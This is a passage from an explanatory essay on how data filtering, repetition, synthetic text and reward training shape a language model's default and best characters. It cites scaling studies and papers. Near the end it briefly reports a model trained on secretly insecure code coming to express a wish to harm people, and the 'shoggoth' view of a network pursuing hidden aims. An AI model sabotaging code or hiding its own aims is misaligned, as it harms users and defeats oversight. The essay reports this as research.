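|---|---|---|---|
| All 746,000 works of fiction | 97 billion | 0.65% | 0.29% |
| A thousand great novels | 0.13 billion | 0.0009% | 0.0004% |

With a plain prompt, the default character reflects these shares, but the model's ability to write like a great novelist when the prompt calls for one depends partly on the size of the network. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) analyse a very simple network that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the network has room for all of them, it learns each one as well as possible, however rare it is. Otherwise, it does best by leaving out the tasks whose omission adds least to the average penalty. For example, if three equally demanding kinds of text make up 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent of the total and the network has room for only two, it will leave out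 the rarest.

The analysis implies that small networks have the most trouble learning rare text, but it assumes unlimited examples. A thousand novels may be too few to learn from, even for a network with ample capacity.

### Why developers want so much text

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a large number of models to find out how the average penalty depends on the size of the network and the amount of text. Their formula, which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, restate, is

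$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the researchers estimated the other constants from their results. $E$ is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. A larger network reduces only the second term, so a developer who runs out of text soon gains little from adding parameters.

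Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on less text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used a similar amount of computation to the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher.

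Most developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 248 for a Qwen model of about the same size. The smallest Llama 3 had roughly 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The ratio is harder to interpret for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 has about 21 training tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, but 673 for each of the 49 billion it uses on each token.

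Developers train on the extra text because a small network trained for longer can match a larger one and takes less compute each time someone uses it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add that this saving lets users sample a small model's answer many times. They used more than 100 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, to work out the best way to divide a compute budget between training and use. The best networks were much smaller than the 2022 rule recommends and were trained on much more text.

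Strictly filtered text can't supply a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4's in a single pass. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used selection from the web, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens out of a crawl of 240 trillion, so such a run would need almost nine passes over it.

### How often good text can be repeated

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure what repetition costs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final penalty was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They then fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If $U$ is the number of different tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth

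$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

new tokens, with $R^{*}$ at about 15.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes over the same text. Some models that made 44 passes got worse during training because they were memorizing the text.

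These models were trained only on the repeated text. In practice, developers mix a scarce source into a much larger supply of fresh text, which slows memorization. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs with such mixtures and finds that 15 to 20 passes over the scarce source could be best. But the best number fell as the models grew, and the largest model tested had only 805 million parameters, so the best number for a leading model may be lower.

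Twenty passes over all the fiction in LibGen would come to 1.9 trillion tokens, or about 6 per cent of a 33-trillion-token training run. A developer could therefore make novels in general a substantial share of the training text, but twenty passes over the thousand great novels would make up only 0.008 per cent of it.

A developer may also have to choose between repeating the best pages and adding fresh but slightly worse ones. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, the larger collection from which it takes the best-scoring tenth. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results on 22 tasks than one pass over RefinedWeb, but only with stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps the parameters small and makes memorization harder. The stronger setting raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to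 0.523, while a model trained once on fresh text of the same quality scored 0.550.

Sedova and colleagues found the opposite when the best slice was very small. Their top 1 per cent contained only 26 million tokens. If that slice made up a tenth of the training mix, a run of 30 billion tokens would repeat it more than 100 times. By that point, models trained on the top 10 per cent had an average penalty of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for models trained on the top 1 per cent. Repeating excellent text may be worthwhile for ten passes but not for a hundred.

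### How developers select

Developers usually start by removing duplicates, since the web contains many copies of the same pages. This is complicated because people tend to copy good pages more than bad ones. Fang and colleagues used several methods to cut DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion to 138 billion tokens, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. The table gives the models' scores on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

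| What they kept | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with every copy | 25.1% |
| One copy of every page, then a random sample | 28.5% |
| A random sample of the original collection | 42.2% |
| One copy each of the pages that ranked highest on both number of copies and classifier score | 46.0% |

In the third method, a page with many copies was more likely to get into the sample but unlikely to get in twice. Removing all duplicates first took away that advantage, and the model then did little better than guessing. The best method used the number of copies as a sign of quality and then kept only one copy of each page.

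The next step is to score the pages. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project rebuilt the method behind FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection of educational web pages from 2024. The developers had a language model rate 450,000 pages for educational value, trained a much smaller network to predict the ratings, and ran that network on all 24.5 billion pages of the original collection. The run took a day and a half on 128 processors, or about 190,000 pages a second. Developers can therefore select for quality even in a collection this large, if a rough selection is enough.

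DataComp-LM, the 2024 project that produced DCLM-Baseline, instead trained a classifier to distinguish a reference set from ordinary web pages. The reference set combined a collection of instructions and model-written answers with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A page scores highly if the classifier rates it as likely to belong to the reference set.

Developers then decide how often to sample each source. With equal weights, unfiltered web pages would have made up 97.3 per cent of LLM-jp-4's training text. The developers compared 13 sets of weights by training a model on each. In the set they chose, books, Wikipedia and academic papers have a weight of 8. The English web pages with the best scores have a weight of 4, and the middle group has a weight of 1. The lowest-scoring 8.9 trillion tokens, about half of the English web pages, have a weight of 0.

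Even with these weights, old novels make up a tiny share of the training text. Based on the published figures, Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, makes up about 0.03 per cent of the collection and about 0.2 per cent of the first training mix. Reddit, which also has a weight of 8, supplies 16 times as many tokens as Project Gutenberg.

Many developers save their best text for the end of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes this in detail for a model called Soofi S. The developers first trained it on 20 trillion tokens of varied text, repeating the best web pages and leaving out the large medium-quality group. They then trained it on another 6.6 trillion tokens, keeping only the top web pages and adding more code, mathematics, worked reasoning and examples of instructions with good answers. During this second phase,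 they reduced the size of each adjustment to the network to a hundredth of its earlier value. The average penalty dropped sharply when the text changed, but the new text may have been easier to predict, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had improved.

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the model trains on 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text four times, then on a final mix of code, mathematics and synthetic text.

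Selection also helps in post-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three versions of a set of example conversations. Training on the most strictly selected version, with 1.1 million examples, gave an average score of 68.8 on six tests, while a broader version with 1.8 million gave 68.0. But the mathematics score fell by about two points.

### What the classifiers count as quality

A page with a high score may not be well written. FineWeb-Edu's scores measure how useful a page would be for teaching, so a plain worksheet on photosynthesis could score higher than a fine short story. DataComp-LM's classifier gives higher scores to text that reads like someone answering a question.

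Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what classifiers of the second kind select. A well-trained one ranks pages by the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{LQ}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{HQ}}(x)$ is how common a page like $x$ is in the reference set and $p_{\text{LQ}}(x)$ is how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 2 per cent of the reference set and 1 per cent of the web, while chemistry problems make up 0.1 per cent of the reference set and 0.01 per cent of the web. The classifier ranks the chemistry problems higher, with a ratio of 10 to 2, although the reference set contains 20 times as many recipes. It looks for pages unlike the ordinary web as much as for pages like the reference set.

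As the researchers filtered pages more strictly, their models generally scored better on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But for several reference sets, the models became worse at predicting the reference text, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. If filtering worked by supplying more text like the reference set, the models should have become better at predicting that text. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing bad pages.

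They also used a classifier to build a reference set large enough to train on directly, then filtered the web again using that set as the standard. A model trained on the reference set got 50.1 per cent on ARC-Easy, and one trained on the newly filtered text got 53.8 per cent. So the text that developers use to define quality may not be the best text for training.

ARC-Easy's own questions gave the highest score on ARC-Easy of all the reference sets tested. That's hardly surprising, but it shows how far "quality" can come to mean "useful for the test". The final mix for Soofi S included paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, though they made up only about 0.05 per cent of it. None of these results measures whether filtering improves a character's prose. Training mixes usually treat books as a single source, giving good and bad novels the same weight.

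### When poor text helps

Filtering discards some useful information, because even a poor page contains some. Mohri and colleagues tested whether a large enough model does better without any filter. They took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version, often for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, including educational pages.

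Most of the filters improved the smallest models, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. The comparison puts the strictest filter at a disadvantage because it left only 14 million tokens, which a long training run had to repeat hundreds of times. The researchers chose this setup to learn what happens when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce.

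Leading developers aren't in that position yet. The researchers estimate that the full 240-trillion-token crawl would beat the RefinedWeb selection only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs to date. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited. This largely reconciles their results with those of Fang and colleagues, who found that strict filtering helped at the amounts of computing power they tested.

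The researchers then added deliberately bad text, made by shuffling the words of other web pages. They mixed in up to eight times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. Every amount except the largest eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model's predictions of normal text. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together.

The benefit depended on the model being able to tell which kind of page it was reading. With twice as many shuffled pages as normal ones, the model predicted normal pages better on average over their full length, but this advantage disappeared at the first token. Nothing comes before the first token to show whether a page is shuffled, so the model has to allow for both kinds. Once it has read enough words to rule out shuffling, it can use what it learned from all the pages. Similarly, poor text can make the character that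 appears when the prompt gives little information about the author less capable, while improving the one that appears when the prompt clearly calls for a good writer.

Text that looks reliable but is false does more harm, because the model can't learn to tell it apart from true text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which often read "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn that claim. They had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. In astronomy, for example, each question had on average about two supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. Most pages did neither, and there are probably fewer myths about exam questions than about health or politics.

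A model may even need bad examples to avoid producing more of them. Mohri and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and others, which argues that training on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, making toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

### Labels, rewriting and generated text

If poor text does harm mainly when the model can't recognize it, developers could label it instead of throwing it away. They could put a quality score or the source's name at the top of each training page, and users could later begin a prompt with the best label. The label would help the model tell good writing from poor, as the winner's name in a chess record helps it tell good play from poor.

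How much quality labels help depends on how accurate they are. Suppose top writers produce 1 per cent of the pages, and a classifier marks all of their pages "excellent", along with 2 per cent of everyone else's. When a prompt begins with "excellent", the probability that the author is a top writer rises from 1 to 34 per cent. Training only on the pages marked "excellent" would give the same probability, but the model would lose what it could have learned from the other 97 per cent. With labels it can learn from every page, though a user who leaves out the label gets the ordinary mix of authors. A label for educational value would also do little to help a user who wants a good short story.

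Another option is to have a language model rewrite mediocre pages. The developers of LLM-jp-4 tested five changes to their training text by continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter model on eight different combinations. The only change with a clear benefit, on one of their two sets of tests, was adding 67 billion tokens of mathematical web pages that another model had selected and rewritten. The gain was small. Reducing lower-scoring web text made no clear difference. The method in *Recycling the Web* (2025) also filters the model-written pages and adds only the best to DCLM-Baseline.

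Rewriting can make a page clearer or turn it into questions and answers, as in some of the web text used for Soofi S. Any new facts have to come from the model that does the rewriting, which may also introduce mistakes.

Developers also generate training text from scratch. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mix of natural, partly synthetic and fully synthetic text, where the fully synthetic text consists of tasks with solutions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generated reasoning problems and articles on chosen topics. A model trained on such a mix imitates simulated characters as well as human writers.

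Training a new model on text sampled at a low temperature can make error averaging permanent. At a temperature of 0.1, the model in the example about the capital of Australia names Canberra 99.9 per cent of the time. If it writes a million pages this way, a new model trained only on those pages will do the same at temperature 1. The new model's default character is more reliable than the people who wrote the original text. Popular misconceptions and clichés would spread in the same way, so a model trained on such pages might be even more likely to write "The rain came down in sheets".

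Developers can reduce the risk of training on generated solutions by checking them first, which adds information from outside the text, as rewards do. DeepSeek-V4's developers filter mass-produced and templated web pages out of its training data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing.

### What remains of the 2023 claim

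The earlier example of 1,000 answers to a physics problem, 900 from beginners, 99 from graduates and one from a specialist, illustrates the effect of selection. Suppose a filter removes nine-tenths of the beginners' answers.

| Training text | Default character | Best available character |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 44% | 99% |
| After the filter | 61% | 99% |
| After a filter that also removes the specialist | 61% | 80% |

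The figures are for a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1. The filter makes the default character much better and leaves the best one unchanged. If the filter wrongly removes the specialist's terse notes as junk, the default character's score barely changes, so a developer who tests only that character might never notice the loss.

In a real network, selection can also improve the best character, because one answer from the specialist may not be enough to learn her physics from. Training on more text by people like her, or making more passes over it, could bring the character closer to 99 per cent. Removing junk that takes up capacity in a small network could do the same. But under the imitation bound, a perfect imitator still cannot exceed 99 per cent at temperature 1.

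Developers can therefore select for the kinds of quality a classifier can recognize, and default characters probably know more and explain things better as a result. The claim that developers can't select for quality is more accurate for literature. Great novels are far too rare to shape the default character, even if the model trains on them 20 times, and the usual classifiers don't measure literary merit.

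Great novels are rare, but a model may still be able to learn from them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that expert readers preferred human imitations of an author to a model's, but preferred the model's once it had been fine-tuned on that author's complete works. Evidently, a few million tokens at most can change a character a great deal if the network has already learned the language from trillions of others.

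## Training by reward, and choosing the best of many attempts

The proof of the imitation bound doesn't apply when someone keeps only a model's good outputs, because those outputs are not a fair sample of what the sources would write. Selecting outputs this way can improve a character's performance without changing the model.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

If a model's drafts of a short story vary in quality as much as its source writers' stories do, a typical draft is at the median. The best of $n$ independent drafts falls on average at the $n/(n+1)$ quantile, because $n$ random points divide a line into $n+1$ gaps that are equal on average. A perfect judge therefore gets, on average, a draft at the 90th percentile by picking from 9, at about the 99th by picking from 100, and at about the 99.9th by picking from 1,000. If the drafts are very similar, though, the best may be hardly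 better than the worst, and it will rank far lower among the writers' stories than among the drafts.

In the earlier physics example, a character sampled at temperature 1 was right 44 per cent of the time and the specialist 99 per cent. With ten attempts and a program that recognizes the right answer, the character succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time. Selection also works where error averaging fails, because the right answer only has to appear once and doesn't have to be the most common. If 60 per cent of writers share a misconception and 40 per cent are right, a low temperature makes the character wrong every time, but with ten attempts at temperature 1 and a reliable checker it succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time.

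All of this depends on how accurately the judge scores quality. The table shows the average percentile of the chosen draft when the judge's scores match true quality perfectly, moderately or poorly, assuming that both quality and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution.

| Drafts | Perfect judge | Correlation of 0.5 with quality | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91st | 71st | 59th |
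| 100 | 99th | 83rd | 64th |
| 1,000 | 99.9th | 89th | 68th |

A moderately good judge with 1,000 drafts does slightly worse than a perfect judge with ten. Real judges can also do worse than in the table, because their errors aren't always random. If a judge likes ornate prose too much, adding more drafts mainly gives the judge more ornate ones to choose from.

### How reward training works

Writing 100 drafts for every request is expensive. Reinforcement learning changes the network so that its first attempt is more like the attempts a judge would have kept. In mathematics and programming, software can do the judging by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version works like this:

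1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network to make every token of the above-average attempts more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely.
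5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, usually at other problems, and the process repeats.

In the third step, a method called GRPO gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

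The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same credit. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write faulty code and then correct it. The final program works, so training reinforces the faulty lines along with the correction.

They also point out that this is close to imitation, since training only on the correct attempts, weighted equally, would be the same as ordinary training on those texts. The model still learns from examples, but the examples are its own successes instead of whatever people wrote, so the average quality of the source writers no longer sets the limit.

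### New ability, or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), but a single attempt would almost always make it look incapable.

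Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

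An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the first measure and lower the second.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training made the model much more reliable on A, but it has almost lost the ability to solve B.

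Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. Of the 25 problems it solved only rarely, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were also ones its base model could solve. The researchers then measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which looked like ones the base model was already likely to write. That last test used only two problems, with 16 solutions to each.

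The researchers conclude that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but they leave open whether much more training would change this. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested, so imitation can add ability if the source is good enough.

*ProRL* (2025) disagreed. In Yao and colleagues' summary, it argued that earlier studies had not trained for long enough, and that prolonged training leads models to solutions they hadn't explored before. Yao and colleagues suggest how both sides could be right. In their analysis, the push that training gives an option is proportional to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average.

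Suppose a model has three ways to begin a problem. A poor method leads to the right answer 10 per cent of the time, a familiar one 60 per cent and a rare one 95 per cent, and the model uses them 69.9, 30 and 0.1 per cent of the time. At first, training pushes the model towards the familiar method about 150 times as strongly as towards the rare one. Once the poor method has nearly disappeared, the familiar method's success rate is close to the model's average, and the rare method starts to gain at its expense. Developers who stop training before then have narrowed the model's range. Continuing may extend it, but with eight attempts per problem, the rare method appears in only about one group of attempts in 125.

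Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 is bound to fall under the standard method, whether or not the model learns something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100 per cent already. More training on the problem can't raise the figure, but it still concentrates the model's attempts on the solutions it already produces most often. Longer training therefore isn't enough by itself to raise pass@256. When they trained a model for 20 passes over the same set of problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

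Training instead on only the problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. Even under standard training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. However, 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256.

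Some evidence suggests that training by reward can add skills the base model seems to have lacked. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that after training on visual and spatial tasks, a model solved problems for which the base model had effectively no valid solutions, however often it tried. The new skills carried over to tests with maps that looked quite different from the training tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple tasks a model can solve lets it build complex chains of reasoning that were absent before.

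This is plausible because success rates multiply over a long chain of steps. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about six times in a million, and even its pass@256 is only 0.15 per cent. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, it completes the proof 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Whether an ability is "new" therefore depends on how many attempts we count.

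The dispute also concerns a different limit from the imitation bound, because Yue and colleagues compare a trained model with its base model, not with the people whose text trained it. A base model that completes a proof once in 200 attempts may be combining steps that no source writer combined. Even if reward training only makes the model produce that proof reliably, the resulting character could still do something none of its sources did.

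### Problems that no source writer had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a good test, since no source writer has published a solution. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

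*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, July 2026) discusses a second case, found using Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is that a polynomial map, which sends each point to another point, can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. This condition ensures that the map never squashes small regions flat or folds them over. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions with a determinant of $-2$ everywhere. It sends three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same place, so it cannot be reversed.

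A student could check this in a few minutes. Tao explains why the example was so hard to find. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients have to be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao calls the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The two-dimensional case is still open. Selection suits searches for examples like this one, because a wrong attempt does little harm and a right one is easy to recognize.

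Language models have also produced mathematical results other than easily checked counterexamples. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of them, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, and that 42 per cent of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on about nine out of ten.

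According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems had become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" by December. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best high-school students. In the few months before the essay appeared, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

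Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades and could read one another's papers. The results therefore meet the hardest of the four yardsticks in the first section, the source writers working together, at least when compared with what those writers had achieved so far. The results don't show how much reward training contributed compared with network size or the computation spent on each problem. OpenAI published its prompts, with summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the 372.

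Some of the achievement is skill composition. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a technique of his own that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, could not be further apart. The technique was already in the literature, but applying it to those problems was new. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians who understand the "clever new ideas" in the papers to be able to do all sorts of new things with them.

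Dearnaley expected models to run out of clever text to learn from, but in the postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* he made an exception for tasks where software can check answers quickly and cheaply, such as Lean proofs and small programming problems. He accepted that developers could generate good training data for these tasks automatically and might push performance to "far superhuman levels". He thought AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before equally able scientists, because it takes much longer to find out whether a piece of science is correct and valuable.

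The results of 2026 support Dearnaley's exception for mathematics. He suspected that checkable tasks would be too narrow to do the same for all of science and engineering, and proofs can't show whether he was right. Nor can a proof checker be used to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, and in these cases people had already decided that the problems were important.

### Why prose is harder to reward

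No program can check whether a short story is good. Developers usually ask people, or another language model, which of two texts they prefer, and train a second network to predict the choices. This reward model gives each text a score $r$. In the standard formula, the probability that a judge prefers text $a$ to text $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}},$$

so a lead of one point means that the judge should choose $a$ 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring texts more likely, as it does with correct answers.

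A good enough judge would help a great deal. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 writers complete "The rain came down" with an excellent ending. Given ten drafts, a judge who always recognized excellent endings would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one, whereas a temperature of 0.5 cut the chance of an excellent ending to 2 per cent. Many people can also recognize fine prose that they couldn't write, so the limit becomes what the judges can appreciate rather than what the writers can produce. If the judges can't tell a story at the 90th percentile from one at the 99th, their choices won't train the model to write the better one.

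Combining many people's preferences brings another difficulty. Suppose a story has ten possible unusual endings, each loved by a different tenth of readers and disliked by the rest, and one familiar ending that nobody minds. The familiar ending beats each unusual one by nine votes to one. A model trained on these votes produces the familiar ending almost every time, although every reader prefers one of the others.

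Even a slight fondness for familiar wording can have a large effect. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of text $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives each text a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose the judges find several texts equally good but add a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ for familiarity. The probabilities of these texts become proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$, exactly as if the temperature had been lowered to $1/(1 + \alpha/\beta)$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, that temperature is 0.5, and the share of "in sheets" in the rain example rises from 30 to 93 per cent. The user can leave the temperature at 1 and still get the cliché, because training has already built the lower temperature into the network's probabilities.

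This is a model of how preference training could pull writing towards the typical, and it doesn't measure how large the bonus is in practice. The loss of variety itself is well established. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have long observed it in models trained on human feedback, and cite two papers from 2024. They also mention a related problem, that optimising hard for an imperfect measure of quality can make the real quality worse. The higher marks that Hu and colleagues' expert prompts earned for structure alone were a mild example of this problem.

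Developers try to correct a model's writing style directly. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how they filter stock phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training text and generate examples of the personality they want. It says this work was largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. Removing a stock phrase takes away one symptom but doesn't give the model a better judge, which the earlier table suggests matters most. Raising the judge's correlation with quality from 0.2 to 0.5 improves the best of 100 drafts by 19 percentile points, while using ten times as many drafts with the poorer judge adds only four.

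### Whether the assistant is still a character

Reinforcement learning rewards an output whether or not any person would have written it. After enough of this training, it's reasonable to doubt that the assistant is still the kind of character a base model simulates. This question is closely related to the dispute over whether training creates new abilities or brings out latent ones. If training only picks out the most capable character the base model could already play, the assistant is still one of that model's characters, but if training builds new skills, at least part of the assistant is new.

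Marks and colleagues favour the view that it is a character. They suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply in each training example, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. This accounts for some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it began to express a wish to harm people, but this didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions.

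The assistant also has human-like habits that nobody seems to have rewarded. One Claude model referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and would deliver the goods in person. In its *persona selection model*, a short introduction to the theory, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

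Marks and colleagues also describe opposing views of how the network relates to the character. Supporters of one view, who illustrate it with a masked monster called a shoggoth, think the network has its own aims and plays the assistant only when that serves those aims. On the other view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. The researchers are unsure how completely their theory explains an assistant's behaviour. They note that post-training creates some internal patterns that the base model lacked. These new patterns may be harder to interpret than the old ones. If so, current research would find mostly old patterns and overstate how much the assistant resembles the earlier characters.

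Written reasoning is a hard case for the theory. Marks and colleagues don't know whether a model treats its reasoning as the assistant's own thoughts or as a calculation that helps it work out what the assistant would say. In the first case, the reasoning should stay readable, because the assistant is a human-like character. In the second, training could turn the reasoning into something no person would write, since the reward depends only on the final answer.

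This matters less for the assistant's ability than one might expect. On their account, the character determines what the assistant tries to do, and the network determines how well it succeeds. They use this distinction to explain mistakes no competent person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. It applies equally to successes. A character with the manner and aims of a helpful human mathematician can prove a theorem that no human has proved, if reward training has given the network the skill.

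## How models' prose fares against trained writers in blind comparisons

No program can judge a story, so researchers show people unlabelled human and AI texts and ask which they prefer. One detailed experiment compared three language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives the fullest statistics. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe the same experiment and include the readers' reasons for their choices and interviews with the writers.

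### Twenty-eight writers and three models

The writers and the models had the same task, to imitate a famous author. With the help of five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and prepared instructions for each. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage by the same author. Each writer or model had to write a version of that passage in up to 450 words, without seeing the original.

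Three of the 28 writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in all. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. The researchers gave the same instructions to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and paired each human passage with one from a model.

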